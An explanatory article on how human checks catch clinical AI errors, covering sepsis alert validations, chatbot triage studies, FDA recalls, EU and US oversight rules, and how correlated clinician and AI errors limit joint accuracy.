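# Human checks on clinical AI errors: how missed diagnoses and false alarms are caught, and how accurate clinician and AI are together

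## What clinical AI does and what counts as an error

Clinical AI is software that assesses what is wrong with a patient from a scan, record or history. Hospitals and screening programmes use it to find cancers on mammograms, to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and, more recently, to suggest diagnoses in plain language. It can make mistakes, such as missing a woman's tumour or flagging a woman who doesn't have one. The usual safeguard is a person or a second test that can catch the mistake before it does harm.

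Clinicians make mistakes too, which is a large part of why people want clinical AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables about 795,000 people a year in the United States. The test of a safeguard is therefore whether joint accuracy, the accuracy of the final decision that clinician and AI reach together, is higher than either would achieve alone.

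The errors discussed here occur when the software works as its makers built it and nobody has tampered with the scan, the model or the training data. Security measures do not prevent errors of this kind, such as missing a tumour that looks like healthy tissue. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's law on AI, likewise list poor accuracy and attacks by third parties as separate risks.

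### Three kinds of system

AI image readers mark what looks abnormal in an image. Some read mammograms, and others read live video during a colonoscopy and point out possible polyps to the endoscopist. In most cases a clinician still decides. An exception is a system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which the system flagged 87.2 percent of those with the disease and cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. No specialist re-read the images at the point of care.

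Record-based alerts calculate a patient's risk from data the hospital already holds, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and notify staff when the risk is high. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using before independent researchers had evaluated it.

Language models such as GPT-4 work on text. A clinician can describe a case and get a list of possible diagnoses, or have the model check the notes for something overlooked. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) observe in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that promoters of these models often present them as a second reader that will catch what the clinician misses. Errors are harder to count in a model's text than in a yes-or-no reading of a scan, because a text answer can be partly right. Sánchez reports that clinical experts who assessed GPT-4's teaching summaries of 184 diseases judged 56.0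 percent sufficient, 28.3 percent partially deficient and 15.8 percent inadequate.

The effort needed to check the AI's output probably differs as well. An endoscopist can check a marked polyp by looking at the marked spot, but Sánchez suggests that checking a fluent paragraph that proposes a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching the diagnosis unaided. No trial in the review tested this hypothesis, but if it is right, a "human in the loop" has a harder task with some systems than with others.

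### From a score to a decision

An image reader or an alert usually produces a number first, say between 0 and 1, and the number alone settles nothing. The manufacturer or the hospital picks a threshold, and the software flags every case that scores above it. Some healthy people score high and some sick people score low, so in practice any useful threshold lets through two sorts of error. A miss, or false negative, is a person with the disease whom the reader clears. A false alarm, or false positive, is a person without the disease whom the reader flags. (A reader is whoever, or whatever software, interprets the case. The same measures apply to both.)

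Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears. A flagged patient's chance of having the disease is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have it. This value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of everyone tested who has the disease, so sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine it.

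In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 1 percent have the disease, and the reader has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reader finds 90 of the 100 sick people and misses 10. It also raises 495 false alarms, because 5 percent of 9,900 healthy people is a lot of people. The positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. In general:

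positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 10 percent of the 10,000 had the disease, a reader with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 900 true flags and 450 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 67 percent. The same software can therefore look excellent in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, and poor in a screening programme, where few are.

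Overall accuracy, the figure that tends to appear in headlines, is nearly useless at low prevalence. The reader in the example classifies 9,495 of 10,000 people correctly, but clearing everyone without checking would classify 9,900 correctly.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose a hospital lowers it, raising sensitivity to 95 percent and dropping specificity to 90 percent. The AI then finds five more sick people and raises 495 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra case. Statistics cannot settle whether this is worthwhile, because that depends on how much harm a missed case does and what the follow-up tests cost.

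The same arithmetic applies to the Epic Sepsis Model, which is used in hospitals, but with worse inputs. Sánchez reports an external validation across 38,455 hospitalisations that found a sensitivity of 33 percent, a specificity of 83 percent and a positive predictive value of 12 percent. These figures imply that roughly 7 percent of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. That is several times the prevalence in the worked example, yet only about one alert in eight was true. The validation also found an area under the curve of 0.63, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Because this measure covers all thresholds, the low result means that changing the alert threshold would not have made the model perform well.

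Breast screening does far better, but false alarms still outnumber the cancers found. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammogram reading, specificity was 98.5 percent. That means about 15 false alarms and 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women.

In the worked example, a clinician might review the software's 585 flags. Someone who dismissed them all unread would be right 85 percent of the time, and each correct dismissal is some reasonable evidence that the next flag is false too. As an invented illustration, a reviewer might weed out 80 percent of the false alarms but have grown sceptical enough to dismiss 20 percent of the true flags as well. False alarms would fall from 495 to 99, but misses would rise from 10 to 28. Reviewing the flags more carefully could not recover the software's own 10 misses, because those cases were never flagged. A reviewer can also err in the opposite direction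 through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking.

### Who decides what the right answer was

All of these counts depend on knowing who has the disease. Researchers score a reader against a reference standard, which is the evidence they take as the truth. For a flagged mammogram, it can be a biopsy. A woman whose mammogram looks clear does not get a biopsy, so researchers have to wait to see whether a cancer is found before her next screening is due. Such a cancer, called an interval cancer, may have been missed on the mammogram or may have grown since.

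Some studies cannot count misses. Trials of AI in colonoscopy usually report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, the rate rose from 40.4 to 54.8 percent with AI. This rate does not measure how many adenomas the endoscopists missed, so it cannot be converted into a sensitivity. Studies of language models often use a panel of experts to mark answers against a scoring guide, so their results are only as reliable as the panel.

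Hospitals face the same difficulty in daily use, usually with less money to spend on it. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they cannot judge how a model performs across a population. Someone has to collect the cases, including those that raised no alert, and establish what was really wrong with each patient.

### Where a check can sit

In some checks, the clinician reads the case and records an opinion before seeing the AI's output. In others, the clinician sees the AI's marks or suggestions while deciding. If the clinician and AI disagree, a further reader can settle the disagreement. Clinicians can also use another test that measures something different, such as an ultrasound scan after a mammogram. After the decision, hospitals can follow up patients and audit past cases, which is too late to help some of those patients but may protect later ones.

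Many programmes combine several of these checks, which are not interchangeable. The retinopathy system described above has no clinician at the moment of decision, so only later tests and review can catch its errors. A check at the point of disagreement adds little work because most cases never trigger it. But when the clinician and AI both get a case wrong, they may not disagree, so the check may not be triggered.

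The order in which the clinician and the model judge a case also seems to matter. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial in which a language model and a clinician both gave diagnoses. The model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48 percent of cases when it answered second, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the analysis after the fact. Still, a second opinion that repeats the first provides little check on it. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge first or in parallel with the model, and that an independent second clinician review cases where the two disagree.

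### What the official texts require

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, which include much medical AI, so that people can oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. The provider can either build them into the system or identify them for the hospital to carry out.

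The Article does not specify whether a clinician should review a case before, with or after the AI. The only fixed procedure it sets out is separate verification by at least two competent people, which applies to remote biometric identification (such as face recognition in public places), not to medicine. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the emphasis on providers because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. This criticism seems fair, because the hospital, not the manufacturer, decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an afternoon.

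Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that date to 2 August 2028. Under the amended law, a system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

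The duty may also be narrowed before it takes effect. The amending regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which include Article 14, because product law already protects patients equally well. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to make the medical device regulations the primary framework for such products. The European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform on 3 December 2026, and the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

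In the United States, human review can help software avoid regulation as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion's four criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, so it remains a device however carefully a clinician checks its output. The second and third limit the exclusion to software that works on medical information and supports a professional's decisions. The fourth, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation,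 so that they need not rely primarily on it.

This condition concerns what the software makes possible, so a product could presumably satisfy it even if hurried clinicians never did the review. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA will consider both time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible. A sepsis alert, which requires a quick response, looks like a hard case under that test.

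For AI that does count as a device, the FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on managing products over their whole life. The World Health Organization published guidance in 2024 on large multi-modal models, which handle images and other data as well as text. Citing both documents, Amoei and colleagues observe that official guidance consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it is working. They add that it gives hospitals no method for measuring, before they switch a model on, how often the model and their own clinicians fail on the same cases.

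## How errors reach patients when nobody attacks the system

A wrong output harms a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. If a sepsis model calculates a risk score that is too high, the hospital's record system can show an alert, a nurse or doctor responds, and the patient gets antibiotics they did not need. If the score is too low, the system can show nothing, so staff carry on with other patients and the patient with sepsis gets antibiotics hours late.

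A clinician can stop this kind of error before it reaches the patient. If a doctor examines a flagged patient and finds no sign of infection, the false alarm takes only a few minutes of the doctor's time. If the doctor is rushed and accepts the alert, as clinicians sometimes do with wrong advice, the patient gets a needless course of treatment.

### Why misses go unnoticed

A false alarm draws a clinician to the patient, and follow-up tests usually show fairly soon that nothing was wrong, but a miss brings no one to check. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems, using the threshold at each that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. Their figures for one of the four, Emory Healthcare in Georgia, imply that out of 1,000 emergency or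 inpatient visits, the model would flag roughly 80, about 60 of them wrongly, and would miss 14 patients with sepsis. Staff would discover the false alarms as they responded to each alert, but to find all 14 missed patients, they would have to check all of the roughly 920 who weren't flagged.

Missed sepsis tends to become apparent within hours or days, while a missed cancer can take a year or more. Some misses are never found, even in research. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the staff missed the sepsis and nobody treated it, the study counted the patient as a correct negative. The measured sensitivity therefore omits cases in which the human check also failed, and the model's true sensitivity is probably somewhat lower.

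In written advice, too, a test that a language model fails to recommend is harder for a doctor to catch than a drug it wrongly recommends, because the omission leaves no text to question. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 20 recent language models and four clinical AI tools on a benchmark built from 100 real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. The systems were scored against specialists' ratings of how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained an error that could have caused severe harm if a doctor had followed the advice directly. (Doing nothing would have carried that risk in 37 percent of cases.) More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

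### The Epic sepsis model before and after 2022

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Several validations, including the one that found a sensitivity of 33 percent, produced widely different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range for the area under the curve of 0.47 to 0.83, from slightly worse than guessing to fairly good. Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the model's apparent predictive ability presumably came from decisions that staff had made.

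Version 2 followed in 2022. Epic replaced the original formula with a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, and let each hospital tune it on its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition, as the outcome to predict, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

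The four health systems kept version 1 running silently, so Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same 227,091 visits. Version 2 did better at every site and threshold. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At 60 percent sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1. Version 2 typically flagged true cases 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, depending on the site.

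The new version is a real improvement, but it still gives staff many false alarms. They would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

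| Version 2 at each site | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The differences between the columns show how much patient mix matters, even after local tuning. To catch 60 percent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set its threshold at 14, while Emory could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, and clinicians would have seen no sign of this on the screen. Wong and colleagues note that Michigan and Oregon contributed only large referral hospitals, where patients are sicker and more of the sepsis begins during the stay, which is harder to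 predict. A single hospital could also start missing more cases without any sign on the screen if its patients changed. New equipment, such as a different scanner, could plausibly shift an image reader's scores as well, though the sepsis study did not test that.

The last row concerns patients whom the model never properly assessed. In the first hour of a visit, its scores are unreliable without a complete blood count, and Epic advises users to disregard them. Patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures. Counting them as unflagged lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60 to about 42 percent. The lower figure doesn't measure harm, because clinicians may well have recognised many of these patients on arrival. But a hospital that knew only the headline sensitivity would overestimate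 how many of its sepsis patients the software covers. AI that reads medical images can also miss patients in this way. In GEMINI, a Scottish breast-screening study, some mammograms never reached the AI.

Wong and colleagues compared the model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no clear further disadvantage for any of them. This is somewhat reassuring, because people often expect a model to do worse for groups that were scarce in its training data. But the comparison used the same definition of sepsis as the rest of the study, so if staff under-recognised sepsis in some group and left it untreated, the comparison would also have missed those cases.

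### Emergencies that chatbots told to wait

When someone at home asks a chatbot about their symptoms, no clinician checks the answer before the patient decides whether to go to hospital. The dangerous error is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs.

The best-known test is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature for consumers, on 7 January 2026, and the team tested it two to four days later, according to the study's supplement. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 percent), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to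 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

Many of these failures seem to have happened because the danger was subtle. The team also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged them. The 33 failures came from two conditions in which the danger lies in how the illness is likely to progress. Of these, 28 involved a worsening asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. In one asthma response, the explanation correctly described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

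The 52 percent figure is much less reliable than it looks, however. It rests on two illnesses, each written up with and without test results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same four emergency write-ups to six other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Under-triage was 17 percent with the original prompt, which demanded a single letter from A to D, 50 percent when the models answered a patient-style message in prose, and 21 percent when they answered that same message with one letter. All the prose answers counted as under-triage fell in the 24-to-48-hour category, but many of them told the patient to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. A physician who reviewed the cases also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

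This means that 52 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of all emergencies that ChatGPT Health would miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test that product, though, so their results don't show that it is safe.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is probably the strongest 2026 study of how often chatbots under-triage, although it covers only psychiatry. It tested 15 chatbots on 28 emergency cases, and 50 clinicians rated the cases independently. The chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies, or 5.5 percent (confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9 percent). For the cases that clinicians agreed were emergencies, the rate was 8.1 percent. The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 errors, so a user could not have identified the errors from the stated confidence. Their explanations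 often described a severe deterioration but justified waiting because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent.

Of 786 wrong answers at all levels of urgency, 763 erred the other way and recommended care that was too urgent. This caution leads to needless visits and could also teach people to ignore the advice. The study is limited because a language model drafted the cases and each message contained every fact the chatbot needed, which few frightened people would manage. Two clinicians judging the same case also picked the same level of urgency only about 63 percent of the time.

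Newer chatbots make these errors too. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8 percent of 50 high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16 percent and Grok 4.1 22 percent. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2 and 17.2 percent and no serious adverse events attributed to AI triage. These studies define under-triage differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but rates between 2 and 22 percent look more typical than 52 percent.

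Missing context is another source of error, and it mostly produces false alarms. People who consult a chatbot at home rarely have vital signs, laboratory results or examination findings to give it. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health chose the right level of urgency in 54.6 percent of responses when it had only symptoms and history, and in 77.9 percent when it also had these data. For patients who could safely stay at home, the data reduced over-triage from 95.3 to 34.4 percent. For example, the chatbot recommended staying at home every time for a sore throat with a negative strep test, but without the test result it sent the patient to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses. The data did not reduce under-triage of emergencies, which was 56.2 percent with the data and 46.9 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

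Details that shouldn't matter can also change a language model's answer. One of the test cases was a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the message left out his normal blood tests, and in none of the 16 when it included them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on their own version of the asthma case. It recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in prose, and none of the 25 times when it had to answer with a letter. Wu and colleagues changed details of their consultation cases in ways that physicians had confirmed shouldn't affect the advice, and every model's score dropped.

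Models also sometimes invent facts, such as a finding that is not in the notes. It is harder to tell from this research how often this harms patients, because NOHARM scores the actions that a model recommends or omits. An invented fact would count only if it changed the advice.

The evidence on race is similarly limited. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0 percent of responses and white patients in 14.3 percent, in cases that were otherwise identical. The data are compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage. The researchers varied only the race stated in the prompt, so they could not tell whether the model had learned less about how illnesses appear in under-represented groups.

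### What product recalls and incident reports can show

Tests like these use prepared cases. Regulators' records cover products in real use, but they only contain problems that somebody noticed.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised in the United States to the FDA's database of product recalls. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause and led to 109 of the events. Physical and biochemical hazards led to another 27, so an AI device can also fail in ways that have little to do with its AI.

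Manufacturers started 43.4 percent of these product recalls within a year of the device's clearance, but 96.6 percent of all the AI devices had no recall in their first year. The 60 recalled devices averaged three recall events each, partly because the researchers counted every pairing of a recall number and a device, so a single fault could count more than once.

Nearly all the devices had reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is similar to one already on sale and does not have to test it prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

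Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation onwards and found a weaker link between missing evidence and recall. Manufacturers recalled 43 of the devices, after a median of 458 days. Where information on clinical studies was missing, the risk of recall at any given time was 1.39 times as high as for devices with published studies, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. The researchers conclude that missing evidence goes with a higher chance of recall, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. It would be surprising if testing made no difference, but these two studies don't settle how much it matters.

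Incident reports are even weaker evidence, because anyone's suspicion can prompt one. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

The most serious reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before its maker added AI, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the agency has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least 10 people. Two patients who had strokes are suing. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is "no credible evidence" that the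 system or its AI caused any injury, and Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The rise from eight reports to a hundred is impossible to interpret without knowing how many operations surgeons performed with the system in each period. If its use grew a great deal, reports would have risen even if the device had become no more dangerous. The figures from Lee and colleagues also lack a measure of use. Sixty of 950 products had a recall, but the figures don't include how many scans each product read, which may vary widely.

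Misses are also less likely than other faults to be reported. Somebody has to discover the missed disease, which may take months, then connect it to what the software did or did not show, and then report it to the FDA. A user can report a frozen screen without any such investigation. Recall counts can also leave out corrected errors. Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if the manufacturer had labelled them as recalls, so a company could fix a model that missed tumours without adding to their total.

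A reported miss may not be an error by the AI. Reuters found at least 16 unconfirmed reports that Medtronic heart monitors, which use AI to sort true alerts from false ones, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and told the FDA that some involved user confusion, but declined to explain each incident fully. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame.

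## Joint accuracy when two readers can fail on the same case

A check helps only when the checker is right about a case that the first reader got wrong. Amoei and colleagues point out that two AI tools can each be 90 percent accurate while one fails exactly where clinicians fail and the other catches what they miss. A hospital comparing the tools on accuracy alone would see no difference. To tell them apart, it would have to score its clinicians and the AI on the same cases and sort every case into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician right, only the AI right, or both wrong.

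The table below does this for 1,000 cases, using figures that Amoei and colleagues invented to illustrate such an audit.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In 80 cases, only the clinician is wrong, so the AI could help correct the error. In 60, only the AI is wrong, and a clinician who followed it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the remaining 15 cases with an error, both are wrong. The percentage of all cases with these shared errors, here 1.5 percent, is the double-fault rate.

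The clinician and the AI disagree on 140 of the 1,000 cases. If the clinician always worked out which was right, only the 15 shared errors would remain, for a joint accuracy of 98.5 percent. If the clinician always accepted the AI's answer, 75 errors would remain. The double-fault rate therefore limits the pair's accuracy, and how close they get to that limit depends on how they handle disagreements. In a meta-analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite, teams did not reliably outperform the better of the clinician and the model working alone.

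In the example, both readers are wrong on 15 of the 1,000 cases in the table, 2.1 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. People often assume that two such different readers fail independently, meaning that knowing one got a case wrong doesn't change the chance that the other did. The expected double-fault rate would then be the product of the two error rates, 9.5 percent times 7.5 percent, which is 0.71 percent, or about 7 cases in 1,000.

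### Two rules for combining opinions

When the answer is yes or no, the simplest ways to combine two readers are to flag a case if either flags it, or only if both do. If the readers' errors are independent among people with the disease, and also among people without it, the results follow from each reader's sensitivity (S) and specificity (C):

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either flags | 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) | C₁ × C₂ |
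| Flag if both flag | S₁ × S₂ | 1 − (1 − C₁)(1 − C₂) |

Suppose a clinician has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, and an AI reader has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Both screen the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sick people found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 80% | 95% | 80 | 495 |
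| AI alone | 85% | 90% | 85 | 990 |
| Flag if either flags | 97% | 85.5% | 97 | about 1,436 |
| Flag if both flag | 68% | 99.5% | 68 | about 50 |

Neither rule improves both measures. Under the first, the pair finds 12 more sick people than the AI alone but raises about 446 more false alarms. Lowering a single reader's threshold has the same kind of effect, so a fair test would compare the pair with a single reader whose threshold produces as many false alarms.

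The 97 percent also depends on the clinician and AI making their misses independently, so that both miss only 3 of the 100 sick people (20 percent of 15 percent). If all 15 of the AI's misses were among the clinician's 20, the pair would find 85, the same as the AI alone, and would still raise extra false alarms. If no misses coincided, the pair would find all 100. Each reader's individual accuracy is the same in all three cases, so a hospital can't use those figures alone to work out how many sick people the pair will miss.

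The second rule requires both readers to flag a case, so a single miss is enough to clear a patient and shared misses do no extra harm. Its weakness is shared false alarms. If the clinician and the AI both mistake the same scars for tumours, those patients will still be sent for further tests.

### Why errors coincide

Two readers can miss the same case without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. As an invented example, suppose that half of all tumours are obvious and half are faint, and that each reader misses 5 percent of the obvious ones and 35 percent of the faint ones. Each reader then misses 20 percent overall. If their misses were independent across all tumours, both would miss 4 percent. Instead, both miss 6.25 percent, nearly all of them faint. Mammography seems to work somewhat like this, since Amoei and colleagues cite a study in which lesions that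 were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. At the time, some safety-critical systems ran several programs written by separate teams and took the majority's answer, on the theory that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

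Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. The test statistic in the paper implies that there would have been about 126 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some programs shared a fault because different students overlooked the same thing. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The common faults examined in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so copying within a class can't explain the pattern.

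Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They argued that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failure predicts, not that they are useless. Advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

A radiologist and a neural network presumably differ more than two computer science students do, but they may still learn from the same material. Amoei and colleagues note that a language model trained on text written by people may pick up the same habits of thought that mislead clinicians.

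Shared errors can also remove most of the benefit of extra opinions. In a cancer diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people without AI help were right 67.8 percent of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 75.6 percent of the time. Simulated committees of these people were right only 70.5 percent of the time, achieving about a third of the expected gain.

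### Auditing the overlap before adoption

Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a language model. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's output. Evaluators then run a fixed version of the model on the same information, score both against a reference standard chosen in advance, and fill in the four cells for each type of case. The hospital also sets a limit beforehand, such as a double-fault rate no higher than 1.2 times the rate expected by chance, with a tighter limit for cases in which an error could do serious harm.

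In the example, the limit of 1.2 times the expected rate is 0.855 percent. The observed rate is 1.5 percent, and its 95 percent confidence interval of 0.9 to 2.5 percent lies entirely above the limit, so the model fails. When errors are rare, even a correlation that most people would call weak is enough to double the share of cases that both clinician and model get wrong. Here the correlation between the clinicians' errors and the model's is only about 0.10.

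Passing is hard because the whole confidence interval must lie below the limit. In an audit of 1,000 cases, a pair can pass with at most 2 shared errors, but a perfectly independent pair would average 7. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3 percent of the time. It would almost never fail either, because failing takes at least 15 shared errors. Nearly every audit of this size would end undecided, and the hospital would have to judge more cases or restrict the model's use. With 20,000 cases, a pair can pass with up to about 145 shared errors. An independent pair would average 142 or 143, so it would still pass only 60 percent of the time.

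Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases. In a large Moscow programme, described below, experts checked 80 scans a month for each AI product, and at that pace the audit would take about 21 years. Amoei and colleagues suggest starting with around 1,000 cases for a different purpose, detecting serious harm. If such harm occurs in about 1 percent of cases, 1,000 cases should contain ten examples, which they describe as the minimum for detecting it and too few to estimate it precisely.

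Aviation engineers have faced a more extreme version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in programs that must almost never fail. Clinical errors are common enough to count, but the rarest and most harmful ones pose a problem closer to the one the engineers faced.

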